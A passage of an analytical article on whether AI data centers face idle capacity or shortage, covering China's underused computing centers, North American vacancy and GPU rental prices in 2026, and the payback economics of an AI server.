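It can take years to get permits, a building and a power supply, so a company that waits until it can see the demand will often be too late to serve it. To be ready in time, it has to commit money based on a forecast. SMIC used to add capacity year by year under long-term agreements with its customers. Zhao told analysts that this had worked well, but it left little room for sudden orders. Cloud companies have a similar reason to reserve space early. Microsoft signed $130 billion of data center leases as it raced to meet AI demand, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026).

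Running short can also cost more than having spare capacity. Suppose an owner loses $3 of profit on each unit of demand it can't serve and $1 on each unit of idle capacity. The standard rule in inventory theory is to add capacity until the chance of having enough is 3/(3+1), or 75%. An owner that follows this rule will usually have some idle capacity but will make more money on average than one that builds for the middle forecast.

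This argument weakens as idle equipment gets more expensive. If an unused unit also costs $3, the right target falls to 50%. The loss on an idle grid connection may be small compared with the sales it makes possible, but chips lose value every month, so a large reserve of them is hard to justify. The rule also assumes that a lost sale is a loss to the industry, when often a rival makes the sale instead. If five companies each hold spare capacity for the same large customer, four of them will be left with it, and the industry will have built too much even though each company's decision may have been reasonable.

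Builders can also hope that lower prices will increase demand. If owners with idle machines cut their prices, customers can afford uses that were too expensive before. This is plausible for AI, where developers can run models for longer on each task or train larger ones. But even if lower prices fill the machines, the revenue doesn't always cover their cost. When a price falls by 55%, a seller has to sell about 2.2 times as much to keep its revenue level. After the telecom boom, bandwidth prices were falling by about that much a year, while US internet traffic was growing by 85% a year. If both figures had applied to a single carrier, its revenue would have dropped by 17% a year despite the growth in traffic.

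## Did China's earlier data center boom end in idle capacity?

Many of the data centers ended up idle, and by most estimates at least half of China's AI computing capacity was still unused in 2026. Most of the idle capacity was in smaller data centers that local governments and inexperienced companies had built, often with chips that few customers wanted. Meanwhile, China's large cloud companies could not get enough good chips.

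### A plan to move computing west

Tom's Hardware connected Zhao's remark to "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program the Chinese government launched in 2022. Most of China's demand for computing is in rich eastern cities, but energy is cheaper in the west, so the government wanted to concentrate data centers there to do the east's computing. It chose eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia but also the region around Beijing. In 2025 these hubs received more than 80% of China's new computing capacity, according to 赵 (2026), in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二*.

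Local governments, state telecom companies, cloud companies and private investors all funded the boom. Reuters (2025) found in government procurement documents that state investment in computing centers rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. Those documents probably cover only a small part of the boom. According to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 128 AI projects from the first quarter of 2025 alone had a combined budget of more than 430 billion yuan. Huxiu's *囤卡三年* (2026) estimates that governments and their investment companies made up about 35% of the investors.

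Much of the private money arrived in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a race to build AI models. MIT Technology Review (2025) described a real estate contractor, Xiao Li, who became a data center project manager in 2023. Traders in Li's circle boasted of obtaining Nvidia chips subject to US export controls, and an H100 could sell for 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market. Toy makers, dye makers and film companies announced computing businesses. Shares in Hongbo, a lottery ticket printer that had set up a computing business in 2022, rose by almost 600% in 2023. 虎嗅网 reported that Hongbo's computing revenue fell by 91% in the first half of 2026 and that its main computing subsidiary's liabilities exceeded its assets.

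### How much stood idle

People in the industry saw empty data centers, but the percentages they gave are hard to compare. The lowest comes from the State Information Centre, which is affiliated with China's state planner. It found that privately held servers used less than 5% of their CPU capacity, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). The finding came from a report on cloud computing and covers only CPUs, the ordinary processors in any server, so it shows little about AI chips.

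In March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported for MIT Technology Review that many new data centers were empty. Chen's sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. According to the summary in AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), the article also repeated a claim in the Chinese press that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. The interviews are good evidence that empty centers existed, but the basis for the 80% figure is unclear. A JPMorgan report that circulated in China in mid-2026 cited a similar estimate for all the country's data centers, a much larger group. 虎嗅网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objected that the estimate combines AI centers with ordinary hosting, cloud and supercomputing sites.

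The best-known figure is from July 2025, when four unnamed sources told Reuters that the centers' utilization was around 20% to 30%. Reuters did not specify what kind of utilization they meant. Huxiu (虎嗅网) lists five kinds that the industry uses, from the share of racks that hold equipment to the share of capacity that earns money.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank affiliated with the industry ministry, has a more precise figure. It counted card-hours, each of which is one AI chip available or working for one hour. In 2025, China's AI centers supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours by this count, and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%.

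That count probably leaves out many chips. Supplying 3.8 billion card-hours takes about 434,000 chips running all year. Growth figures in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) imply that China had about 790 EFLOPS of AI computing in mid-2025 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). An H100 delivers roughly a thousandth of an EFLOPS, so reaching that total would have taken about 790,000 H100s, and most of China's chips were weaker. If the academy left out the big technology companies' private clusters, which were busier, the true national share would be higher than 36.8%.

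### Why the customers didn't come

Distance is the usual explanation. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 2,000 kilometers away takes at least 20 milliseconds. The program aimed for a maximum delay of 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager at a server company told Reuters that many western centers had missed that target. The delay from some regions to Shanghai is as high as 100 milliseconds, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary by a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences.

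Such delays rule out high-frequency trading and some self-driving systems. But a chatbot user would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second in an answer that takes several seconds, and training a model does not require quick replies. Distance therefore probably explains less of the idle AI capacity than commentators suggest. 虎嗅网's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) describes how Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia have all attracted large technology companies. Ulanqab has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing.

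The project manager also told Reuters that investors and local governments had expected government bodies and state-owned companies to buy the computing power, and so built without considering what the market needed. Over a year later, the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), also described projects that began without clear customers, and whose owners discovered only after construction that local companies needed far less computing power than the owners had planned for.

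Local officials had little reason to check. Their superiors judged them on the investment they attracted, the racks they installed and the computing power of those racks, according to 虎嗅网. A center could meet all three targets before it had any customers. Local governments also paid construction subsidies. China had 458 tenders related to AI centers in 2024, and even Dong'e, a county in the eastern province of Shandong, had planned a 1.5 billion yuan center. Dong'e is far from the west, so its plan is better evidence of bad incentives than of building in the wrong region.

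The chips were another problem. US export controls made Nvidia's best processors hard to get, so many centers installed Chinese ones. But most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and adapting it to other chips takes time and may cause faults. Customers accepted this for Huawei's Ascend chips, which have fairly complete software. 郭 reports that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips had more business than they could handle, while most of those with lesser brands stood idle. At one project that 经济日报 describes, the operator's staff did not know the chips' software well, but utilization rose above 80% once the manufacturer's engineers came to work on site.

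Demand also changed while the centers were being built. In 2023 and 2024, local planners expected many companies to train large models from scratch, which takes thousands of closely connected chips. But most companies wanted to run or adapt existing models. Sixth Tone places the construction boom just before the arrival of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models became popular in early 2025. China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Large cloud companies handled much of this work by selling ready-made access to models. 虎嗅网 puts the price of that access at roughly a tenth of the cost of renting chips.

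### Project limits and a national network

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, began a nationwide review in early 2025. It tightened scrutiny of data center projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the commission also intended to require a minimum utilization rate and a customer's agreement to buy the computing power. Cancellations were already increasing, from 11 projects in 2023 to more than 100 in the following 18 months.

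AI computing capacity kept growing despite the limits, reaching 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 新华网's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). More than 500 AI centers were in use by mid-2026, and almost 400 more were planned or under construction. But the government did steer more of the construction into its chosen areas. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) reports that the eight hubs and three newer zones had over 85% of the capacity by the end of July 2026.

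Officials planned a national network to pool and sell spare computing from existing centers. An owner would register its idle chips, and the network would find a customer, send the work and bill for it. In a May 2025 plan, the industry ministry aimed to have common standards and identification systems by 2026 (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). Chen Yili, an engineer at the academy that produced the card-hour figures, presented a target of connecting public computing nationwide by 2028. Chen told a conference that users would only have to specify how much computing they needed, without worrying about the underlying chips.

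Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* says it is difficult to combine Nvidia's CUDA software with CANN, Huawei's equivalent, in one cloud service. A network can fairly easily send a whole job to a center with the right chips. Splitting one job among different chips is much less efficient, partly because the faster ones have to wait for the slower ones. Neither method helps a center whose chips can't run the customer's software. Data center owners also need a trustworthy way to measure what each of them has supplied and divide the payment, which 经济日报 said in November 2026 was still missing.

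Officials have made more progress in monitoring the centers than in filling them. The network had connected 578 pools of computing across all 31 mainland provinces by October 2026, according to 郭. Gao Wen, head of the Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July that a live national database covered 70% of computing resources, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The National Data Administration gave a lower figure in August, when its monitoring platform covered 1,450 of 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59%. Neither Gao nor the administration said how much work the network had sent to idle chips.

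### Were the centers still idle in 2026?

The most favorable official figure for 2026 came in July, when the industry ministry announced that the *shangjialü* (上架率) of the country's computing facilities had reached 71.4%. This is the share of rack space with equipment in it. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) translated it as the "overall utilization rate", which an English reader could take to mean that the machines were busy. Sixth Tone had reported an official goal of getting at least 60% of data centers "online" by the end of the year, apparently 2025. If this also referred to rack space, China could meet the goal even if the chips in the racks were idle.

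Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, gave a much lower figure at an industry conference in Shanghai in mid-2026, saying that AI chips in Chinese centers averaged below 30% utilization. Zhang explained that useful computing equals rated computing multiplied by how efficiently the chips run and how fully they are loaded. Efficiency averaged 0.6 and load averaged 0.5, which gives 0.3. 虎嗅网 concluded that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing was wasted on idle machines, but by Zhang's formula only half the capacity was idle, while the rest ran at 60% of its rated speed.

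| Figure | What it measures | Facilities | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Use of ordinary processors | Privately held servers | Reported October 2024 | State Information Centre, in The Star |
| Up to 80% unused | Not specified | Newly built computing | Early 2025 | Chinese press, in AIwire |
| 20% to 30% | Not specified | Centers from the boom | July 2025 | Four unnamed sources, in Reuters |
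| 36.8% | Card-hours used, as a share of those supplied | AI centers, probably not all | 2025 | Ministry-affiliated academy, in 虎嗅网 |
| Under 30% | Useful output against rated output | AI centers | Mid-2026 | Zhang Jin, in 虎嗅网 |
| 71.4% | Rack space with equipment in it | All computing facilities | End of June 2026 | Industry ministry, in 周 and 唐 |

These averages combine owners with very different utilization rates. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly any cards in its cloud servers were idle. Wu had an interest in saying so, but 经济日报 also reported that the leading internet companies' clusters were running at full load. It added that a leading AI developer had stopped taking new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its computing capacity. Small and medium-sized centers, older data centers and local government platforms had most of the idle capacity.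 郭 puts utilization at 25% to 45% at most state-owned and western centers with around a thousand chips, compared with 60% to 85% at the best centers of that size.

Rental prices fell sharply for low-end servers. One provider's monthly price dropped from 30,000 yuan to less than 6,000, according to 虎嗅网. The hourly price of an H100 fell from over $7 in early 2024 to about $3.40, though prices in dollars may reflect the world market more than China's. The newest chips remained scarce. 虎嗅网 describes the previous generation as hard to rent out, but 郭 reports that the market valued some high-end models at 70% of their original price after five years. Brand and software may matter as much as age.

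Chinese factories could not make enough good chips to cover the shortage. Huxiu (虎嗅网) estimates that SMIC's 7-nanometer-class lines could make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million Chinese-made ones. Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad while data centers at home stood idle.

Nobody seems to have published figures that follow the same centers from 2025 to 2026, so we can't tell how many of the idle ones found customers. Estimates of the share of capacity in use stayed near 30% while total capacity almost tripled in the year to June 2026. If that share was constant, customers' use of computing almost tripled too. China therefore had plenty of new demand, but much of it went to new chips at large companies and did little to fill the centers that already stood empty.

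### What could happen elsewhere

Local officials' targets and the mix of chips are largely specific to China. American builders can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, and the largest of them run their own AI services. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top US hyperscalers outspent China's four biggest technology companies on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. In China, it was the technology giants that kept their machines busy, so it is reassuring that such companies dominate the American boom. Grid limits also make speculative data centers harder to build in the United States than in China. Rui Ma, a China technology analyst, told Fortune (2025) after touring China's AI industry that there was no real debate there about whether data centers would have enough electricity.

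Demand could change in the same way in any country. A data center usually takes two or three years to build, and a new generation of AI chips arrives about once a year, so a company that designs a center for today's largest training runs may open it when customers want something else. Smaller companies that borrow to buy chips before they have tenants are also at risk, as the lottery ticket printer Hongbo was. Hongbo's American equivalents are usually computing specialists, but they too would have few other uses for the chips.

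Comparisons between China and North America can also exaggerate the difference. 郭 contrasts China's 36.8% utilization with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centers. The Chinese figure measures chip use, while the vacancy rate measures space without a tenant. The closest Chinese equivalent is the 29% of rack space that was empty in June 2026, which is still far more than 1%.

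## Are AI data centers idle or short of capacity in late 2026?

Outside China, AI data centers were mostly short of capacity in late 2026. Landlords in the main North American markets had almost no space left to rent, even though supply had grown by a third in a year. Rental prices for AI chips rose for much of 2026, then slipped in November as more capacity came up for rent. It is harder to tell how much the rented chips were used. Some chips were probably also waiting for electricity, a problem that more customers would not solve.

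### Almost no space to let

Property firms report vacancy as the share of data center capacity, measured in megawatts of power, that no tenant has leased. Power often runs out before floor space does. CBRE's *State of the Market* describes older air-cooled buildings where a few racks of AI chips take much of the power and leave part of the floor unused. The landlord of such a building has little capacity left to lease, even though the building might look half idle.

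CBRE, a commercial property firm, follows eight main markets in North America. The market figures in CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) add up to 148 megawatts available at midyear, out of about 10,900, or 1.4%. Northern Virginia, the largest of the eight, had 10.8 megawatts free, and tenants had already taken everything due to open there in 2026, according to CBRE's *Colocation Insights*. Supply in the eight markets grew 33.7% in a year, yet vacancy fell from 1.6% to 1.4%, and asking rents rose for every size of lease. Overbuilding would have left more empty halls and probably lowered rents. Space is easier to find elsewhere. CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can’t Keep Up with Demand* (2026) puts worldwide vacancy at 6.7% in the first quarter.

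JLL, a rival property firm, publishes much larger numbers than CBRE. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that tenants "absorbed" 25 gigawatts in North America in the first half of 2026, while CBRE counted about 1.5. CBRE counts the space tenants newly occupied, minus the space they left, in its eight markets. JLL covers the whole continent. Its 25 gigawatts is more than twice the existing capacity in CBRE's eight markets, so JLL apparently counts leases when tenants sign them, which makes its figure closer to a measure of orders.

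Those orders grew very quickly after Zhao spoke. In February, JLL counted more than 35 gigawatts under construction in North America, with 92% already committed, according to *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026). By August it counted 66 gigawatts, with 95% committed. Hyperscalers were building 28 of those 66 gigawatts for themselves, and those projects presumably count as committed from the start. Without them, the committed share would be about 91%, which is still very high.

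None of this refutes Zhao. In his account, the builders felt certain that they would need the data centers. Companies that certain would sign leases, so vacancy would be close to zero whether or not they had work for their machines. A landlord's vacancy rate would also have missed most of the fiber glut, because the carriers owned the excess fiber themselves.

Some leases may also reflect the same demand counted more than once. Steele describes AI companies leasing capacity from hyperscalers, which in turn lease it from neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips). JLL takes this as a sign of scarcity. But an AI developer that asks three suppliers for the same capacity could lead all three to lease buildings, much like Zhao's traveler trying several airlines for one seat. If that is happening, some of the 66 gigawatts will be surplus when the buildings open, and the surplus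 won't show up in vacancy figures before then.

### Chip rents rose, then slipped

Rents for AI chips, most of which are GPUs (graphics processing units), respond to changes in demand much faster than building leases do. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a large group of GPUs to "trying to buy drugs". Rents were still climbing in the fall. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), which cites an index from the firm Ornn.

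The price had already peaked during those three months. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about SpaceX's price cuts, gives Ornn's figures for the fall from recent highs. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reported that SemiAnalysis' contract prices fell 10% in November for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, and the GB300, which combines the B300 with an Nvidia general-purpose processor. For most contracts, it was the first monthly fall on record.

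| Rent | Period in 2026 | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Ornn index | Three months to early December | Up 40% | 中财网 |
| B200, Ornn index | From early November | Down about 9% | Parekh |
| H200 (older generation), Ornn index | From early November | Down 16% | Parekh |
| B300, Ornn index | From mid-October | Down 24% | Parekh |
| B300 and GB300, SemiAnalysis contract prices | November | Down 10% | 华尔街见闻 |
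| Small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX's asking price | November | Down 20% to 35% | Parekh |

SemiAnalysis attributed the November fall to new supply. For most of 2026, large AI developers and hyperscalers had reserved almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years, because they could raise money more easily than smaller buyers. Hardly anyone could rent for less than three years, so a handful of deals set the price. Then several sources of supply appeared together. An Nvidia program with smaller cloud companies was bringing more than 600 megawatts to market, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX, which also runs AI data centers, was building up to 3 gigawatts. About 300 megawatts more needed new tenants because US export rules had cut off the overseas tenants. By early December, a buyer could book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

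This explanation is plausible, though SemiAnalysis is not a complete outsider, since it also helps AI developers find chips to rent. Prices can fall because supply grew or because demand shrank, but SemiAnalysis reported that trading had increased as prices fell. If demand had shrunk, trading would more likely have decreased.

Rental indexes are also imprecise. In mid-October, neocloud deals for Nvidia's H100 averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 for the H200 in late November, although the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. A gap that large probably comes more from the types of contract each index covers than from the chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* rejects implausibly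 large price jumps and reuses a source's last price for a while if the source misses an update. This keeps out errors but could delay the first sign of a sharp fall.

Even so, the B200's 40% price rise in three months is too large to attribute to method. People were paying more for chips they could use immediately, including after the November dip.

### How busy are the rented chips?

The tenant of a fully leased data center may not have installed all its chips, and the installed chips may sit idle at times or run below their rated speed, the two problems that Zhang Jin described in China. Suppose, for illustration, that the tenant installs enough chips to use only 90% of the power it leases, and that those chips have work for 70% of the hours and run at half their rated speed when they do. The data center then does 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%, of the computing it could do in theory, even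 though its vacancy rate is zero. Some loss of each kind is normal, so even a well-run center would fall short of 100%.

The most dramatic figure for unused chips outside China, 95%, comes from an opinion article, *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), which is a weak basis for such a precise number. It also covers only enterprises, or ordinary companies that use GPUs in their business, which are a small part of the boom. Steele puts a typical enterprise requirement at 500 kilowatts to 3 megawatts, while hyperscalers lease hundreds of megawatts at a time. Sherman's full headline adds that AI startups can't get computing power. Both claims could be true, because an idle chip in a bank's own server room doesn't relieve a shortage in the rental market. China had a similar split between idle local centers and busy technology companies.

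Landlords' contracts hint that some larger tenants may not use all the power they reserve. Tenants used to pay for the electricity their servers drew. CBRE reports that more US landlords now set "take or pay" floors, under which a tenant pays for at least 60% to 85% of its reserved power, even if it uses less. Landlords may want these clauses partly because utilities demand similar minimums from them, but the clauses would matter little if every tenant were sure to run near its limit. Even with these clauses, a fully leased center could be using only 60% of its power.

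Whether hyperscalers have idle chips has to be inferred from what they buy. Alphabet's Google makes its own AI chips but also pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power under an agreement that runs to June 2029, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). A company with many idle chips would have little reason to do that. Google could still have idle chips that are older or in the wrong place, but the price it pays makes a general surplus unlikely.

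Musk's statements also suggest a shortage, but they deserve less weight because he has computing capacity to rent out and talk of a shortage helps him do so. He said in early December that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent chips to run its Grok models, so that it could use all the capacity it had not rented out at Colossus 2, one of its data centers, to train new models. He also said that Google wanted more of SpaceX's computing power. The statement about renting chips is more credible than the one about Google, because SpaceX would have to pay for any chips it rented.

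### Supply and use both grow fast

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the first ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

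According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's stock of AI chips could do 2.6 times as much computing as a year earlier, and its capacity to run AI agents was 4.6 times as large. Each unit of rated computing could therefore do about 77% more agent work (4.6 divided by 2.6). Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, and they need memory to hold a lot of text as well as computing power. Chips with the same rated speed can therefore differ widely in how many agents they serve.

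To keep all these chips as busy as they were, use has to grow about 8% a month to match the growth in computing power, or nearly 14% a month if agents did all the work. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that use grew much faster in November, when customers paid for 79% more tokens than in October. The average price per token fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, compared with 40% the month before.

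One month of data is weak evidence, and tokens are an imperfect measure of work. If customers switched to smaller models, the average price would fall and each token would need less computing, so the chips' workload would have grown by less than 79%. Some trackers saw token growth slowing, according to 中财网. Spending, the more cautious measure, rose 8%, down from 40% in October. At 8% a month, it would still grow 2.5-fold in a year, about as fast as computing capacity is growing.

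In Parekh's comparison, B200 rents rose by 48% from late August to late November, while token prices at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell by 49%. Token use apparently grew enough to more than make up for the lower price of each token. If use had stayed the same, developers should have wanted fewer chips and rents should have dropped. Higher rents and lower token prices also reduce the margins of companies that rent chips and sell tokens, which affects whether full data centers can pay for themselves.

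The largest AI developers are expanding faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. IT之家 reports that from December it is due to pay SpaceX alone $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is almost as much as its total for the third quarter.

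Frontier labs are easy to track, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that others use much of the world's AI computing capacity. The article doesn't fully break down this remainder, but its likely candidates include smaller developers of language models, companies that run freely available models, and systems that recommend posts or products, generate video or control robots. Estimates of token use probably miss most of this work, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is worth doing, which leaves the largest gap in the case that the chips are busy.

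Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how much the world's AI chips could deliver if they all ran one model, the Chinese Kimi K2.6, and compares that with the trend in demand. It concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents. AI companies would then raise the price of their best models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. The result depends on the growth in demand continuing, which people who fear a glut doubt. But it does show that existing chips could run short without any new use for AI, if agents became more popular.

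### Chips without power

An AI chip can also stand idle because its owner has nowhere to run it. The building may be late, the utility may not have connected it to the grid, or the cooling may not suit the new chips. From the outside, this looks the same as a lack of customers, since either way the owner has paid for chips it isn't using. An owner without enough customers should stop building and cut its prices, while one without enough power should finish the substation as fast as it can and perhaps delay its next order of chips. China's limits on new data centers were a reasonable answer to centers without customers, but similar limits in Virginia would have made the shortage of data center capacity worse.

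There is good evidence that American data center projects have been delayed. Innis (2026), in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies*, reported that late projects caused construction in the major markets to fall in 2025 for the first time since 2020, even as vacancy reached a record low. *Data center new builds diminish even as demand rises* (2026) attributes the decline to difficulty getting permits and power. Construction rebounded in the first half of 2026 to a record 7.5 gigawatts in CBRE's eight markets, so a loss of demand is unlikely to have caused the fall.

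Bottlenecks vary by location. In Northern Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy processes connection requests in batches, which lengthens the wait. A CBRE broker quoted in *Supply and power constraints drive strong data center rent growth* (2026) said that California's grid was at capacity and that users had to join the queue for power several years in advance. Some developers install their own generators while they wait for a grid connection. Buildings that have power may still need work before tenants can use them. CBRE reports that fitting out a data center for a tenant used to take weeks and now takes several months, and that converting an air-cooled building to liquid cooling can add more than six months.

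The shortage of data center capacity for new chips may grow in 2027. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that makers will ship 23.3 million AI chips that year, up from 16.3 million in 2026. If each chip needs 1 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the 2027 chips alone would require 23 to 47 gigawatts. JLL counts 66 gigawatts under construction in North America, but that capacity will open over several years, and tenants signing leases in mid-2026 were mostly contracting for 2028. Retiring older chips will free some power, and some new chips will go to other regions. Even so, these estimates help explain why 中财网's main worry, despite otherwise healthy rents, is chips outpacing data centers' ability to install them.

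Rents for running chips are probably the best way to tell whether other chips are idle for lack of customers or lack of power. Rents fall when customers are scarce, because owners compete for them, and rise when power is scarce, because chips in storage can't be rented out. Musk's terms for renting capacity fit a power shortage, since he wanted only GB300s that were already installed and switched on. By this test, a lack of power explains most of 2026 better than a lack of customers, although the November price cuts need another explanation.

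Chips in storage also distort the supply figures, because Epoch bases its estimates on chip sales and so includes chips that nobody has plugged in yet. The capacity in operation may have grown less than 2.6-fold, which would help explain how rents could rise while Nvidia sold so many chips. A count of the chips awaiting power would show how large this effect is, but their owners have little reason to publish one.

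### SpaceX's price cuts

The best new evidence for a glut came from SpaceX in late November. It cut its hourly price for each Blackwell chip in a small cluster from $15–$15.50 to $10–$12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was already offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market rate. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reported the same facts, but it relied on the same SemiAnalysis report as Parekh and IT之家, so the accounts don't confirm one another.

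Anthropic may also leave altogether. Its executives told bank analysts in November that the agreement with SpaceX would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more capacity. The two companies were negotiating at the time, so neither statement is reliable. But from early 2027 the contract can end on 90 days' notice, so a data center can go from fully rented to largely empty in three months. Anthropic supplied nearly a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

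At $5 an hour, 50,000 H200s would bring in only about $180 million a month, or 6% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX. A developer whose computing budget is growing fourfold a year may just be replacing old chips with better ones, in which case the owner of the old chips bears the loss. It would be more worrying if nobody rented the H200s at $5 an hour.

Musk said that prices were falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast networks, and that rents for large clusters with such networks were still rising steeply. His claim is self-serving but makes technical sense, because nobody can train a large model on scattered small clusters. It also fits SpaceX's own price cuts, which applied to small clusters. China's centers with around a thousand chips had the same problem.

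There is some evidence of overcommitment beyond SpaceX. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who describe AI startups that rented more servers than they could use and were quietly passing them on. Brokers see such deals early, but they can't say how common they are across the market. Because these startups had signed leases, they counted as demand in every figure for rented chips. While the market stays tight, other companies take over the surplus and the chips stay in use. If many tenants tried to shed capacity at once, it would become clear that some of the machines counted as rented were idle.

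By early December, the AI data center market had not turned from a shortage to idle capacity. Vacancy and pre-leasing figures from midyear are too old to show a turn in November, so the evidence for one would have to come from rents, and B200 rents were still well above their September level. The hyperscalers had also raised their spending plans for the year in October.

### Had the builders worked out the uses?

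Zhao's premise in February was that the companies building data centers had not fully worked out how they would use them. They seem to have found enough uses for the capacity that has opened since. Much of the new work comes from AI agents, especially those that write software. Epoch reports that OpenAI's own researchers were doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at customer prices. This is weaker evidence of demand than customers' spending, because using its own product is cheaper for OpenAI than buying it is for customers. By November, Zhao himself was describing AI computing as scarce.

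Zhao's premise is more plausible for data centers that haven't been built yet. Companies signing leases for 2028 can't know what their customers will want then, or how much computing each task will need. According to 华尔街见闻, SpaceX plans to offer part of its 3 gigawatts for short-term rent on the principle that demand will follow once the capacity exists, which is almost the same attitude Zhao described. CBRE notes that much of the construction in new markets depends on AI training companies with short histories, which it considers a credit risk for landlords.

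But a company can know what it will use its chips for and still order too many. The startups now passing their servers on to others presumably had a use in mind when they rented them. They misjudged how many they needed, and a clearer idea of the purpose would not necessarily have prevented that.

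## Could data centers that are full today still fail to pay for themselves?

They could. An owner pays for a data center over many years, so a shortage in late 2026 shows only that the first years are going well. An AI server can earn back its price in little more than a year at December's rents. But many of the centers under construction will open in 2027 or 2028, when rents may be much lower. Their expected income also depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which plan to spend many times their current revenue on computing. OpenAI's revenue covers only about half of its costs, and investors have to cover the rest.

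### What one server has to earn

Suppose a company buys a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips for $500,000. This price is an assumption, because large buyers rarely disclose what they pay. It allows $40,000 for each chip, a price Rajgopal uses as an example, and $180,000 for the server's other parts and its share of the network. Suppose also that space, electricity, repairs and staff cost $60,000 a year, that customers rent the chips for 80% of the hours, and that the owner pays lenders and investors 10% a year on the money not yet recovered from the server. That money averages half the server's price, so the payments add $25,000 a year.

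| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, divided by years of life | $166,700 | $83,300 |
| Financing | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Space, electricity, repairs and staff | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total yearly cost | $251,700 | $168,300 |
| Rent needed per chip per hour | $4.49 | $3.00 |

Ornn's index put the rent for a B200 at $8.92 an hour in early December. At that rate, a server with eight of the chips, rented for about 56,000 chip-hours a year, would bring in about $500,000 a year. After running costs, it would earn back its price in about 14 months. Rents would have to fall by half before the owner lost money on a server that lasts three years, and by two-thirds for one that lasts six.

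A more expensive server narrows this margin. Each extra $100,000 in price raises the hourly rent the owner needs by 68 cents over three years, or 39 cents over six. Some owners also earn less than the index price because they signed long contracts when rents were lower.

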